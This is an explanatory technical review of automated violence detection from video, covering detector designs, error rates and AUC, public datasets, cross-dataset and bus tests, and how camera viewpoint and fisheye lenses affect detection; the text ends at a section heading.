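# How camera viewpoint, lighting, resolution and crowding affect automated violence detection in vehicles and public places

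## How a camera-based violence detector works

A violence detector is software that scores how likely a video is to show violence, such as a fight or an assault. Violence detection is one branch of incident detection, the wider task of spotting dangerous events on video, which also covers falls, weapons, intrusions, crashes and overcrowding. The demand comes from a shortage of staff to watch the cameras. *Real-world Anomaly Detection in Surveillance Videos* (Sultani, Chen and Shah, 2018) called the ratio of cameras to human monitors unworkable.

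*An Overview of Violence Detection Techniques* (Mumtaz, Ejaz and colleagues, 2022) traces the field back to 2002. For the first decade or so, engineers chose by hand what to measure, such as the speed of a movement or the angle of a limb, and a simple classifier sorted the results. Deep neural networks, which learn useful patterns from labelled examples, have since replaced most of that work. They often do well on footage similar to their training footage and much worse on other footage, partly because of how the system gets from camera images to an alarm.

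### From camera to alarm

Five seconds of video from a camera above a railway platform, recorded at 30 frames per second and 1280 by 720 pixels, contains 150 still images of about 920,000 pixels each. The camera compresses the video before sending it, often with the H.264 or H.265 standard, which stores much of each frame as differences from neighbouring frames and discards fine detail. *Safety After Dark* (Barthelemy, Iqbal and colleagues, 2024) describes a system like this at Wollongong station in Australia. The compressed streams travel over a private link to a server, which decodes them, groups the frames in batches of 32 and runs a neural network on each batch.

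The detector gives one score to each clip, a short piece of video usually lasting one to a few seconds. Most detectors use only some of the frames, because neighbouring frames are nearly identical. *Privacy-Preserving Smart Surveillance with Cross-Dataset Violence Detection and Decentralized Evidence Governance* (Coşkun, Çolhak and colleagues, 2026) uses 16 evenly spaced frames. For the platform clip, that is about one frame every third of a second, so most of a quick shove can happen between two sampled frames.

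The software then shrinks each frame to the size the network accepts, commonly 224 by 224 pixels, which leaves about one-eighteenth as many pixels. Shrinking also squeezes a wide picture into a square, so people appear a little over half as wide as they should for their height. *SSIVD-Net* (Aremu, Li and colleagues, 2022) warns that this distortion may hurt performance.

The network computes a score between 0 and 1 from these frames, and the system raises an alarm if the score exceeds the alarm threshold. Some systems add a filter at this stage because a single odd frame can briefly raise the score. The snatch-theft detector in *Interpretable Human Activity Recognition for Subtle Robbery Detection in Surveillance Videos* (2026) uses hysteresis, a rule that makes the output slow to switch between "normal" and "suspicious", to suppress isolated false alarms.

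Finally, the alarm reaches a person. At Wollongong, it appears on a web page for security staff. In the design by Coşkun and colleagues, it starts a recording, which the system encrypts immediately. By default, a majority of an appointed group must approve before anyone can view the recording.

### The main designs

Networks differ in the visual evidence they rely on. A convolutional network slides filters, which are small grids of learned weights, across an image, and each filter responds to one local pattern. In 3D convolution, the filter also spans several frames, so it responds to both how a patch of the image looks and how it changes, such as when a forearm moves fast towards a head. *Bus Violence* (Ciampi, Foszner and colleagues, 2022), which presents a dataset of violence staged on a moving bus, tested a variant called SlowFast. This network has two parallel paths. The slow path processes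 a few frames to capture appearance, and the fast path processes many frames to capture motion.

A different design runs an ordinary image network on each frame separately and passes the results, in order, to a recurrent layer that keeps a running memory. The usual layer is the LSTM (long short-term memory), which updates its memory *c* at frame *t* like this:

c(t) = f(t) × c(t−1) + i(t) × new(t)

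Here new(t) is the information the current frame could add, and *f* and *i* are gates, numbers between 0 and 1 that set how much of the old memory to keep and how much of the new information to add. The network classifies a clip using the appearance of whole frames and their order. A plain LSTM receives a summary of each frame and loses track of where in the picture things happened. Sudhakaran and Lanz (2017), in *Learning to Detect Violent Videos using Convolutional Long Short-Term Memory*, rebuilt the gates out of convolutions so that the memory keeps the layout of the image. On clips of ice hockey, their version reached 97.1% accuracy against 94.6% for the plain one, with an eighth of the parameters. The hockey clips have since become too easy to show differences between designs. Kollias, Senadeera and colleagues (2025), in *DVD*, left them out of their comparison because a fairly standard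 network had already scored 100% on them.

A detector can also take motion as its input. One method, which needs little computation, is to subtract each frame from the next, so that whatever stayed still cancels out. Sudhakaran and Lanz gained about one percentage point on the hockey clips by feeding their network these differences instead of the frames. Optical flow takes more computation. It estimates how far and in which direction the picture moved at every pixel. *RWF-2000* (Cheng, Cai and Li, 2019) lists the assumptions behind this calculation, which are that brightness stays constant from one frame to the next, movements are small, and neighbouring pixels move together. A flickering lamp or a shaking camera breaks those assumptions.

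On RWF-2000, the set of surveillance clips that Cheng and colleagues published with their paper, their network reached 75.5% accuracy from optical flow alone, 84.5% from colour images alone and 87.25% from both. In the combined version, the flow branch outputs values between 0 and 1 that multiply the colour branch's output, which suppresses parts of the scene with little relevant motion. On an older collection of crowd scenes, I3D, a standard 3D network, did slightly better from flow alone (88.89%) than from colour alone (86.67%). That result fits poorly with Cheng and colleagues' explanation that bad flow estimates caused the weak results on those scenes.

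Body-keypoint methods use a pose estimator to mark each person's joints, such as the shoulders, elbows and hips, and discard nearly everything else in the picture. A second model then classifies the resulting stick figures. Aparicio Borjas, Elías Nieto and colleagues (2026) detect pushing this way in *Human Activity Recognition Method for Moderate Violence Detection*. They compute how far each body leans and the angles between shoulders and hips, then give those numbers to a random forest, a classifier that combines the votes of many decision trees. Discarding clothing and background ought to help the method work in a new place, but the method depends entirely on finding the joints.

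A milder step in the same direction is to find the people and cut away the rest of the frame. *Vi-SAFE* (Chang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) did this before passing the video to a simple network that samples frames across the clip, and accuracy on RWF-2000 rose from 77% to 88%. The paper's comparison lists a keypoint method at 87.8% and 3D convolution at between 82.8% and 87.2%. That ranking deserves little weight because at least two of the figures match those Cheng and colleagues published in 2019 for networks without pre-training (prior training on a larger, more general collection), a handicap most current systems do not have.

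Vision-language models are general models that take images or video with text and answer questions about them. They can answer questions about violence without being trained on it. Thuau, Haidar and colleagues (2025), in *Frugal Federated Learning for Violence Detection*, gave several of these models 24 frames per clip and asked whether the clip was a fight scene, yes or no. The best, Ovis2-8B, answered correctly on 95.8% of the clips in the Real-Life Violence Situations dataset, while the smaller Ovis2-4B was correct on 60.75%. These models can use anything visible in the frames, including objects, setting and posture, but 24 still frames capture little fine motion.

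Other systems first turn the video into text. *Evaluation of Vision-LLMs in Surveillance Video* (2025) describes a method that captions frames and uses a language model to find the anomaly in the captions. In *What Helps Language-Model Agents Review Violent Video?* (2026), a vision-language model describes every four seconds of video in at most 40 words, and a reasoning model works from those descriptions together with detected objects, sounds and speech. If a description omits a shove, the reasoning model may get no information about it.

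Naming the type of crime is harder for these models than answering yes or no. In *Federated Learning for Video Violence Detection* (2025), the best untuned model reached 65.31% accuracy across the categories of UCF-Crime, a large collection of surveillance videos. The models tended to answer "normal" when uncertain, so an alarm system using them would often raise no alarm in unclear cases. To limit running costs, Thuau and colleagues recommend a small 3D network for routine scoring, with the large model reserved for complex scenes.

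### Counting the errors

Suppose a developer tests a detector on 200 clips, half of them violent, and counts the outcomes.

| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 100 violent clips | 70 | 30 |
| 100 non-violent clips | 5 | 95 |

The missed-alarm rate is the share of violent clips that raise no alarm, here 30%. The false-alarm rate is the share of non-violent clips that raise one, here 5%. Accuracy is the share of all clips that the detector classifies correctly, here 165 of 200, or 82.5%. A detector with 5 missed fights and 30 false alarms would have the same accuracy but would be very different for a security office to use.

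Accuracy also depends on the proportion of clips that are violent. Kollias and colleagues criticise the "artificial" balance of RWF-2000 and UCF-Crime, which contain equal numbers of violent and non-violent videos. A camera recording around the clock in five-second clips produces 17,280 clips a day, almost all of them peaceful. A detector with a 5% false-alarm rate would raise about 860 false alarms a day. A detector that never raised an alarm would be more than 99.9% accurate on most days.

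Both error rates depend on the alarm threshold, and lowering it misses fewer fights but raises more false alarms. AUC (area under the curve) doesn't depend on a particular threshold. It is the probability that a random violent clip scores higher than a random non-violent one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. If three violent clips score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and three non-violent ones score 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, the violent clip scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, giving an AUC of 0.89. But with the threshold at 0.7, the same detector misses two of the three fights. A good AUC therefore means only that a good threshold may exist, and someone still has to find it for the camera in question.

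A model that answers only yes or no has no threshold to tune. Thuau and colleagues report AUCs for four vision-language models on 800 clips. For three of them, the AUC equals the accuracy, as happens when a model gives only yes-or-no answers on a balanced test.

### The footage detectors learn from

Five public datasets recur in this field, and all of them draw on YouTube.

| Dataset | Size | Real or staged | Cameras |
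|---|---|---|---|
| RWF-2000 | 2,000 clips of 5 seconds | Real | Surveillance |
| Real-Life Violence Situations | 2,000 clips of about 5 seconds | Real, with some film scenes | Mixed |
| Surveillance Camera Fight | 300 clips of 2 seconds | Real | Surveillance, mostly still |
| SCVD (Smart-City CCTV Violence Detection) | About 500 videos, cut to 5–10 seconds | Real; staged videos removed | Surveillance |
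| UCF-Crime | 1,900 uncut videos, 128 hours | Real | Surveillance |

Sources disagree about which cameras recorded the Real-Life Violence Situations dataset. Ciampi and colleagues classify it as fixed surveillance footage. Kollias and colleagues describe a mixture of surveillance footage, film scenes and other recordings, while Aremu and colleagues list surveillance and mobile phone footage. The evidence better supports a mixture. *A lightweight convolutional neural network architecture for violence detection in video sequences* reports that the peaceful half of the dataset shows people walking, playing, singing and eating. A network could therefore score well just by telling agitated movement from calm.

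Aktı, Tataroğlu and Ekenel (2020) introduced the Surveillance Camera Fight dataset in *Vision-based Fight Detection from Surveillance Cameras*, using scenes from cafés, bars, streets, buses and shops. Their best network on this dataset reached 72% accuracy, compared with 98% for their best on hockey, and they attributed the gap to the variety of the scenes. The dataset has only 300 clips, a fifth of them held back for testing, so each test clip accounts for more than one percentage point of accuracy.

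UCF-Crime works differently from the rest. It covers 13 kinds of event, among them 50 videos of fighting and 50 of assault, and the training labels state only that something happened somewhere in a video. Sultani and colleagues cut each video into 32 segments and trained their network on pairs, one video with an incident and one without, to minimise

loss = max(0, 1 − highest score in the incident video + highest score in the normal video)

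This trains the detector to score the most suspicious moment of the first video higher than that of the second, without anyone marking the exact seconds by hand. The dataset also excludes any video in which the incident was unclear. That is sensible for training, but a test on the remaining videos leaves out the unclear footage that a working camera will record.

### Shift

Shift is a difference between the video used to train a detector and the video it processes in use. The images can change, as when a punch is filmed from the ceiling or in the dark. The definition of violence can also change, so that the same images should be classified differently. For example, boys wrestling on a judo mat and on a station platform may look much alike, and more night footage or a sharper lens will not help determine which scene should raise an alarm.

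Definitions of violence differ between datasets. Aktı and colleagues counted a fight only if it had reached the point where someone ought to intervene. Cheng and colleagues accepted any "subjectively identified" violence, including robberies, shootings and explosions. Sultani and colleagues note that the same behaviour can be normal in one setting and anomalous in another, and their system raised false alarms when people suddenly gathered to watch a relay race.

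Violence detectors often mistake friendly contact for fighting because both can involve fast, close movement. For this reason, *A dataset for automatic violence detection in videos* (Bianculli, Falcionelli and colleagues, 2020) includes clips of actors hugging, clapping and giving high fives. *Efficient Human Violence Recognition for Surveillance in Real Time* reports one false alarm in a 2024 test on 87 peaceful street videos from Peru. In that video, one man fell while another tried to hold him up, a scene the paper describes as confusing even for a human viewer.

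A cross-dataset test, which trains on one collection and tests on another that the developers withheld entirely, can change both the image and the definition of violence. Four changes to the image matter most in vehicles and public places. Camera viewpoint affects which parts of a body are visible, and a blow filmed from overhead makes a different pattern from one filmed side-on. Darkness reduces contrast and adds noise, while passing lights change the brightness of things that have not moved. Low resolution, whether from distance, a cheap camera or heavy compression, leaves fewer pixels on each person. Crowding causes more occlusion, where one body hides another, and adds movement unrelated to the fight. On a packed night bus all four occur together, so a drop in accuracy does not by itself show which of them caused it.

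## What happens to the alarms when a detector is moved

### From one dataset to another

A cross-dataset test imitates installing a finished detector behind unfamiliar cameras. Coşkun and colleagues ran a full set of these tests in 2026 on SCVD, RWF-2000 and Real-Life Violence Situations, using 6,105 clips in total. They dropped SCVD's separate class of armed violence so that every clip was either violent or normal. They chose the final version of each network before running it on a withheld dataset, so those clips could not influence the choice.

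Their most accurate network on the merged test uses a bidirectional LSTM, which processes the frames forwards and backwards. Its accuracy depended heavily on whether the training data included footage from the test dataset.

| Trained on | Accuracy on SCVD | Accuracy on RWF-2000 | Accuracy on Real-Life Violence Situations |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCVD | 99.4% | 63.6% | 62.7% |
| RWF-2000 | 67.9% | 82.8% | 69.7% |
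| Real-Life Violence Situations | 63.2% | 60.9% | 96.7% |
| SCVD and RWF-2000 | – | – | 78.0% |
| SCVD and Real-Life Violence Situations | – | 66.7% | – |
| RWF-2000 and Real-Life Violence Situations | 73.8% | – | – |
| All three | 99.4% | 82.8% | 97.7% |

After training on SCVD, the network classified 99.4% of held-back SCVD clips correctly but only about 63% of clips from the other two datasets, where guessing would give 50%.

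Only about 19 percentage points of the fall from 99.4% to 63.6% on RWF-2000 came from training the network elsewhere. The same design reached only 82.8% after training on RWF-2000 itself, so the difficulty of the footage accounts for the rest. On Real-Life Violence Situations, the network trained elsewhere scored 34 points lower than the one trained on that dataset (62.7% against 96.7%). Thuau and colleagues found that vision-language models, which they had tuned on neither dataset, also did worse on RWF-2000 than on Real-Life Violence Situations. They interpret the gap as sensitivity to the dataset, but it could also mean that the RWF-2000 clips are harder.

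Adding a second training dataset helped in every case, though not equally. Accuracy on Real-Life Violence Situations rose to 78.0%. On RWF-2000 it reached only 66.7%, even though the same network scored 98.2% on held-back clips from its two training datasets.

When the network was trained on all three datasets, its accuracy on the merged test of 918 held-back clips was 93.5% and its AUC was 0.98. The drop disappeared because the training now covered every dataset in the test. It would not cover a new place, such as a newly equipped bus, so these figures are a poor guide to how the network would perform there. The extra footage also did not improve accuracy on RWF-2000, which was 82.8% whether the network trained on that dataset alone or on all three.

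### Violence staged on a moving bus

In 2022, Ciampi and colleagues tested how violence detectors perform when moved to public transport. They put three cameras in a bus that drove around a closed depot in Gliwice, Poland, making stops, for three hours in daytime. Ten actors, who changed clothes between scenes, got on and off and acted out fights, robberies and attacks on the bus's equipment. The recordings contain one hour of violence and two hours of ordinary travel.

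The researchers cut the video into clips of 16 to 48 frames, which at 25 frames per second is about 0.6 to 1.9 seconds. Three people labelled the clips and two more experts removed the wrong ones. The team then discarded non-violent clips at random until 700 violent and 700 non-violent clips remained.

Ciampi and colleagues tested on all 1,400 clips and trained on Surveillance Camera Fight, Real-Life Violence Situations or RWF-2000. They tried six network designs with either colour frames or frame differences as input, which makes 36 combinations of design, input and training dataset. They trained each combination five times on different random splits and averaged the results. The table shows two of the designs with colour input. ResNet 3D is a standard 3D convolutional network.

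| Network | Trained on | Missed-alarm rate | False-alarm rate | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SlowFast | Surveillance Camera Fight | 42% | 6% | 0.90 |
| SlowFast | Real-Life Violence Situations | 77% | 4% | 0.68 |
| SlowFast | RWF-2000 | 83% | 0.4% | 0.78 |
| ResNet 3D | Surveillance Camera Fight | 61% | 3% | 0.87 |
| ResNet 3D | Real-Life Violence Situations | 60% | 19% | 0.67 |
| ResNet 3D | RWF-2000 | 89% | 0.4% | 0.76 |

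SlowFast trained on Surveillance Camera Fight tied with its frame-difference version for the highest accuracy of the 36, at 76%, but it still missed about 294 of the 700 violent clips. When trained on RWF-2000 instead, it raised almost no false alarms but detected only about one violent clip in six.

In the non-violent clips, passengers only sit, stand or walk. Passengers on a real bus also hug, dance, play-fight or run for the door, so low false-alarm rates on these clips, such as 0.4%, are not evidence of similar rates in service.

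Training on Real-Life Violence Situations often produced many more false alarms than training on RWF-2000. Eight of the twelve combinations trained on Real-Life Violence Situations had false-alarm rates above 10%, and the highest was 43%. None of the twelve trained on RWF-2000 exceeded 3%. SlowFast stayed at 3% to 4% after training on Real-Life Violence Situations, so the training footage alone does not determine the balance between misses and false alarms. Misses were more common than false alarms in all 36 combinations.

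A later experiment produced the opposite imbalance. In *Performance Analysis of X3D-XS Architecture for Cross-Domain Real-World Violence Detection*, Hasibuan, Dewi and Ichwan (2026) trained a small 3D network on film fights and tested it on the Real-Life Violence Situations dataset. Its accuracy was 49.5%. It caught 92% of the violent clips but, judging from the published figures, also raised an alarm on about 95% of the non-violent ones.

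Hasibuan and colleagues then trained the detector on film fights, ice hockey fights and the staged clips of Bianculli and colleagues together. It now detected 94% of the violent clips but also raised alarms on about 70% of the non-violent ones. Hasibuan and colleagues consider this a favourable way to fail because a person can quickly dismiss a false alarm. At that rate, however, a camera recording five-second clips around the clock would raise about 12,000 false alarms a day, which is hard to accept for continuous monitoring.

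Results on Bus Violence have improved since 2022, but the newer tests are easier. *Robust Violence Detection in Heterogeneous Surveillance Videos using a Dual-Branch Spatiotemporal Network* (Aung, Kusakunniran and colleagues, 2026) reports 89.07% on it after training on nine merged datasets. The paper names Kranok-NV as the unseen dataset, so Bus Violence was apparently among the nine. *Enhanced smart commuting with artificial intelligence for intelligent health and safety monitoring* (Hossam, Tamer and colleagues, 2026) used Bus Violence for both training and testing in a safety system for school buses.

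In tests of this kind, the training and test clips were filmed on the same bus, with the same cameras and the same ten actors. Hossam and colleagues describe the cameras as synchronised, so a careless random split could put one camera's view of a kick in the training set and another's view of the same kick in the test set.

Gallo's doctoral thesis, *Real-Time Violent Action Detection in Urban Buses Environment* (2026), also includes Bus Violence in its training data. Gallo reports that models trained on standard datasets often fail on buses, and that adding footage from a full-size bus simulator markedly improved results on scenes inside vehicles. This supports the 2022 finding that general footage prepares a detector poorly for a bus, but it does not show how well a 2026 network would do on Bus Violence if trained without bus footage.

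### When the ranking is good and the threshold is wrong

After training on Surveillance Camera Fight, ResNet 3D had an AUC of 0.87 on the bus and still missed 61% of the violence. The same scores can produce both figures because AUC does not depend on the alarm threshold.

An invented example shows how far the two can separate. A network usually computes an unlimited raw score first and converts it to a number between 0 and 1 at the end. The conversion preserves the order, so the example can use raw scores. Suppose that, in the place where the developer trained the detector, the scores follow two bell curves with a standard deviation of 1. Non-violent clips centre on 0 and violent clips on 2.5, and the developer sets the threshold halfway between, at 1.25. If Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x, then

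missed-alarm rate = Φ(1.25 − 2.5) = Φ(−1.25) = 11%

false-alarm rate = 1 − Φ(1.25 − 0) = 1 − Φ(1.25) = 11%

AUC = Φ(2.5 ÷ √2) = 0.96

The √2 appears because AUC compares two independent scores, and the difference between them has a standard deviation of √2.

Now the operator installs the detector in a bus where every score falls by 1.5, perhaps because nothing in the picture much resembles the training footage. Violent clips centre on 1.0 and non-violent ones on −1.5, but the threshold is still 1.25:

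missed-alarm rate = Φ(1.25 − 1.0) = Φ(0.25) = 60%

false-alarm rate = 1 − Φ(1.25 + 1.5) = 1 − Φ(2.75) = 0.3%

The two curves are as far apart as before, so the detector separates violent from non-violent clips equally well, and its AUC is still 0.96. Lowering the threshold by 1.5, to −0.25, brings both error rates back to 11%.

If instead only the violent scores fall by 1.5, as might happen when seats hide the blows, the detector again misses 60% of the violence, but the curves overlap more and the AUC drops to 0.76. Setting the threshold at 0.5 now balances the two error rates but leaves both at 31%.

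| | Missed-alarm rate | False-alarm rate | AUC | Both error rates after the best reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original place | 11% | 11% | 0.96 | 11% |
| All scores fall by 1.5 | 60% | 0.3% | 0.96 | 11% |
| Only violent scores fall by 1.5 | 60% | 11% | 0.76 | 31% |

A developer cannot tell from the miss rate alone whether the threshold is misplaced or information has really been lost. The developer can correct a misplaced threshold by resetting it on footage from the new place, but lost information calls for domain adaptation or new training.

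The bus results show both problems. If ResNet 3D's scores followed bell curves of equal spread, its AUC of 0.87 would allow a miss rate and a false-alarm rate of about 21% each. Ciampi and colleagues measured 61% and 3%, so much of the miss rate came from the threshold. But a false-alarm rate of 21% means about 3,600 false alarms a day on one camera, and holding that rate to 3% brings the misses back to about 60%. A new threshold would therefore not make this detector fit for use. For the convolutional LSTM of Sudhakaran and Lanz, whose AUC on the bus was between 0.52 and 0.56 whatever the training dataset or input, hardly any threshold would do better than guessing.

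With a fixed threshold, the miss rate can vary widely between training runs of the same network. When Ciampi and colleagues trained SlowFast five times on different random splits of Surveillance Camera Fight, the miss rate on the bus averaged 42%, with a standard deviation of 17 percentage points. The standard deviation of the AUC was less than 0.01, so the five networks ranked the clips about equally well even though they missed very different numbers of violent ones.

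Coşkun and colleagues' results show the same separation between datasets. On Real-Life Violence Situations, their SCVD-trained bidirectional LSTM had an AUC of 0.84 and an accuracy of 62.7%. A version that used convolution across frames ranked the clips less well, with an AUC of 0.79, but classified 70.0% correctly. With bell-shaped scores, an AUC of 0.84 would allow about 76% accuracy at the best threshold, so the bidirectional LSTM lost a good part of its accuracy to a poorly placed threshold. When trained on Real-Life Violence Situations and tested on SCVD, it had an AUC of 0.65. On a balanced test, that would allow only about 60% accuracy, so a new threshold could recover little.

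In Hasibuan and colleagues' experiment, the network trained on all three sources was no better at telling violent clips from non-violent ones than the network trained on hockey alone. The AUC was 0.666 for the combined network and 0.669 for the hockey network. The combined network caught 94% of the violent clips, compared with 47% for the hockey network, but false alarms rose from about 24% to about 70%. Hasibuan and colleagues credit the variety of the combined training set with making the network more sensitive to violence, but lowering the hockey network's threshold might have had much the same effect.

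Rendón-Segador, Álvarez-García and Soria-Morillo (2024), in *Transformer and Adaptive Threshold Sliding Window for Improving Violence Detection in Videos*, proposed a threshold that adjusts automatically, after the performance of their detector, CrimeNet, had fallen by 20% to 30% across datasets. They describe this as an effective solution, but their own example suggests that it can be only a partial one. CrimeNet's AUC was 0.70 after training on UCF-Crime and testing on XD-Violence, another large video collection. No single new threshold can fix such a poor ranking of violent footage above non-violent footage. A threshold that changes over time may help somewhat more, because it can take the surrounding scores into account.

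### Why a drop has no single cause

Ciampi and colleagues suggest that changing light, difficult camera angles and poor image quality probably explain the failures on the bus. All three are plausible, but the experiment did not vary them one at a time. Each camera had its own position and resolution, and one had a different type of lens.

| Camera | Resolution | Violent clips | Non-violent clips |
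|---|---|---|---|
| Fisheye, middle of the bus | 1280 × 960 | 212 | 240 |
| First corner camera | 960 × 540 | 222 | 210 |
| Second corner camera | 352 × 288 | 266 | 250 |

These conditions change together from camera to camera, so their effects cannot be told apart. If a detector missed more fights on the 352 × 288 camera than on the 960 × 540 one, the cause could be the lower resolution or a seat back blocking the view from that corner. The fisheye camera recorded the most pixels, but its lens bends the picture and spreads the pixels over a wider view. The published error rates pool all three cameras, and splitting them by camera would not separate these effects. A cleaner test would shrink the 960 × 540 clips in software and run the detector on both versions, so that only the resolution changed.

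The bus footage also differs from the training datasets in much more than the cameras. The background outside the windows moves, and actors performed the violence, whereas most of the training footage shows real incidents. The definition of violence in Bus Violence includes robbery and kicking the equipment, while the one in Surveillance Camera Fight covers only fights. A detector trained on Surveillance Camera Fight is therefore unlikely to raise an alarm when a passenger snatches a bag. Some of the 42% that SlowFast missed may be acts that were not defined as violent in its training data. How many is unknown, because the published results do not separate fights from theft and vandalism.

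Clip length is another difference, and it may matter a great deal. *Short-Window Sliding Learning for Real-Time Violence Detection via LLM-based Auto-Labeling* (2025) compared two ways of preparing training video from UCF-Crime. A model trained on the long videos reached 55.75% accuracy, apparently on RWF-2000. After the researchers cut the videos into clips of one to two seconds and relabelled them with a language model, accuracy rose to 83.25%. This 27.5-point gain, with no change in the source of the footage, is as large as many of the losses that researchers attribute to a change of scene.

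This makes it hard to explain why training on Surveillance Camera Fight gave the best results on the bus clips. It is by far the smallest of the three training datasets, so the amount of data was not the reason. Its two-second clips are closest in length to the bus clips, some of its scenes take place on buses, and it consists of surveillance footage, while Real-Life Violence Situations mixes in other video. Any of these could have helped, but the 2022 experiment does not show which did.

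Errors in the datasets add a little more uncertainty. *CUE-Net* (2024) shows a non-violent clip from Real-Life Violence Situations that is labelled "violent", so a detector that classifies it correctly is marked wrong. Overlap between datasets can instead raise scores, because a detector may already have trained on a supposedly unseen clip. *FuseMamba-VD* (2025) reports a search for duplicates that found one video in both the RWF-2000 training set and the Real-Life Violence Situations test set, which is far too little overlap to change the overall results.

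Bus Violence also barely tests two of the hardest conditions, darkness and crowding. Ciampi and colleagues varied the light by driving in the sun and parking in deep shade, but they recorded everything in daytime. With ten actors, the bus was never close to full. The miss rates of 42% to 89% in the table above therefore come from a fairly empty bus in daylight and don't measure how much darkness or a packed aisle would raise them.

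## Camera viewpoint

Two cameras on the same bus can record the same punch very differently because of where they are mounted, even in the same light and at the same resolution. Detection also depends on which viewpoints the training footage included. The driver-activity tests described below suggest that an unfamiliar viewpoint reduces accuracy more than a poor one.

### How a punch becomes image motion

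A simple camera model places each point of the scene in the picture by the rule

x = fX/Z

Here Z is the point's distance from the camera along its axis, the line running straight out from the lens. X is the point's sideways distance from that axis, and f is the focal length in pixels. The result, x, is the point's horizontal distance from the centre of the picture in pixels. Vertical positions follow the same rule.

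Take a punch that travels 0.6 m, thrown 3 m from a camera with f = 1,000 pixels. (On a picture 1,280 pixels wide, that gives a field of view of about 65 degrees.) If the fist moves across the view, X grows from 0 to 0.6 m and Z stays at 3 m:

movement = 1,000 × 0.6 ÷ 3 = 200 pixels

If the fist comes towards the camera from 0.2 m off the axis, X stays at 0.2 m and Z shrinks from 3 m to 2.4 m:

movement = (1,000 × 0.2 ÷ 2.4) − (1,000 × 0.2 ÷ 3) = 83.3 − 66.7 ≈ 17 pixels

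A punch thrown toward the camera produces one-twelfth as much movement in the picture as the same punch thrown across the camera's view. Once the software has shrunk the frame to 224 pixels wide, the fist moves 3 pixels instead of 35. A fist exactly on the camera's axis would not move in the picture at all and would only look a quarter larger by the end of the punch.

A punch thrown at 45 degrees to the camera's axis still moves about 165 pixels, so the loss of visible motion is severe only for blows aimed almost straight towards or away from the camera. This is a concern in a bus, where a camera at the front looks down a narrow aisle and people in the aisle mostly face forwards or backwards.

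Detectors that rely on optical flow or frame differences lose the most accuracy, because motion is their main evidence. Methods that use 2D body keypoints also lose accuracy. When an arm points at the lens, the shoulder, elbow and wrist appear at almost the same spot in the image, and the skeleton they form hardly changes during a punch. *V-VIPE* (2024), which proposes a camera-independent description of body pose, says the key challenge is that one 3D pose produces very different 2D projections. Networks that use colour images, including vision-language models, may lose less accuracy because posture and faces remain visible.

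### Height, tilt and overhead mounting

Cameras in public places usually hang high and tilt down. If a camera is 2.5 m above the floor and a passenger's chest is at 1.3 m, the line of sight to the chest slopes down at 50 degrees when the passenger stands 1 m away along the floor. At 5 m it slopes down at only 13 degrees, and the passenger looks about a third as large. A single camera therefore covers a range of viewpoints. A detector could work in one part of the camera's view and fail in another, and a single error rate for the whole camera would hide the difference.

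Camera tilt also distorts the angles that some keypoint methods measure. The pushing detector of Aparicio Borjas and colleagues uses how far each body leans, but even with a level camera, a person leaning directly towards the lens appears upright.

When the camera is directly overhead, a level punch moves across the image and produces plenty of motion, but stamps and other downward blows move along the camera's line of sight and produce less. The greater problem is that the head and shoulders hide the trunk, the legs and often the hands. In crowded buses, people hide one another less in an overhead view, but Gorelik, Karrow and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-View In-Cabin Monitoring System for Public Transport Vehicles*, note that it makes reasoning from body pose harder.

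### Fisheye lenses, seats and windows

Vehicle cameras often have fisheye lenses so one camera can cover the whole cabin. The rule x = fX/Z doesn't work for such a wide view, because X/Z grows without limit as a point approaches 90 degrees from the axis. A common fisheye design instead makes a point's distance from the picture's centre proportional to its angle from the axis. At 180 degrees across 1,280 pixels, the picture has about 7 pixels per degree. The punch thrown across the view at 3 m spans about 11 degrees, so it moves about 80 pixels instead of 200.

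A fisheye lens on the ceiling also makes people appear to lean outwards from the centre of the picture, so one passenger looks upright, another sideways and a third upside down. Convolutional filters trained on upright people respond less well to rotated ones, and pose estimators trained on ordinary photographs also work less well on them.

Seat backs hide the arms and legs of seated passengers from cameras at the front or rear. A keypoint method then has to estimate the missing joints or leave them out, and a method that first finds and crops each person may miss the person altogether. *Pioneering In-Cabin Monitoring*, a white paper from the German research institute Fraunhofer IOSB, compared five camera positions by rendering two people in a computer model of an Audi A3 as seen through a 120-degree lens. From low on the driver's side, the steering wheel blocked much of the view. From high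 on the passenger's side, the passenger could hide the driver. The institute's experts preferred a position near the rear-view mirror, and noted that the front seats would not block a camera in the roof above the back row. The comparison relied on judgements of rendered images and did not measure any detector's errors.

A moving vehicle adds motion behind the windows. If a bus travels at 36 km/h past parked cars 8 m from the camera, at 30 frames per second the cars shift by

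1,000 × (10 ÷ 30) ÷ 8 ≈ 42 pixels per frame

A punch that covers 200 pixels in 0.15 seconds moves about 44 pixels per frame, so street scenery can move through the image as fast as a fist. Frame differences and optical flow detect both movements. Keypoint and person-cropping methods discard most of the scenery, but they can mistake images of people for passengers. Gorelik and colleagues installed four cameras in a bus, and from one of them they rejected 14,265 detections and kept 8,475. Across the cameras, most of the rejected detections were pictures or symbols of people, and some were reflections or duplicates.

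### In-car violence from above and from the front

Capozzi, Barbosa and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Vehicle Occupant-Invariant Models for Activity Characterization*, tested violence detection on two sets of in-car video from Bosch. Their 3D convolutional network received eight frames from each one-second clip, and nobody appeared in both the training and test clips. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the percentage of violent clips classified correctly and the percentage of non-violent clips classified correctly. Guessing gives 50%.

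| | Overhead camera | Front camera |
|---|---|---|
| Lens | Fisheye | Ordinary |
| Groups of occupants | 74 | 9 |
| One-second clips | 32,739 | 46,838 |
| Balanced accuracy | 65.3% | 82.8% |
| Best result after reducing dependence on individual people | 69.4% | 86.6% |

The 17-point gap is consistent with an overhead fisheye view being harder, but the experiment does not isolate viewpoint. The two sets also differ in the vehicle, the number of groups and which acts counted as violent. The front-camera set has only nine groups, so its test clips can show only a few of them, and those may have been easy to classify. The front view also looked more like the general videos used to pre-train the network. Capozzi and colleagues' methods for making the network less dependent on individual people raised both results by about four points, so the gap remained.

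Capozzi and colleagues' keypoint experiment points to a more specific problem with overhead views, where the pose estimator often put people's joints in the wrong places. From the front, a network that received only coloured dots for each person's joints matched or beat the one that received colour images. From above, keypoints brought no improvement. Pose estimators have improved since 2022, but in the 2026 bus recordings discussed below, their results still vary considerably from camera to camera.

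### The same action from another camera

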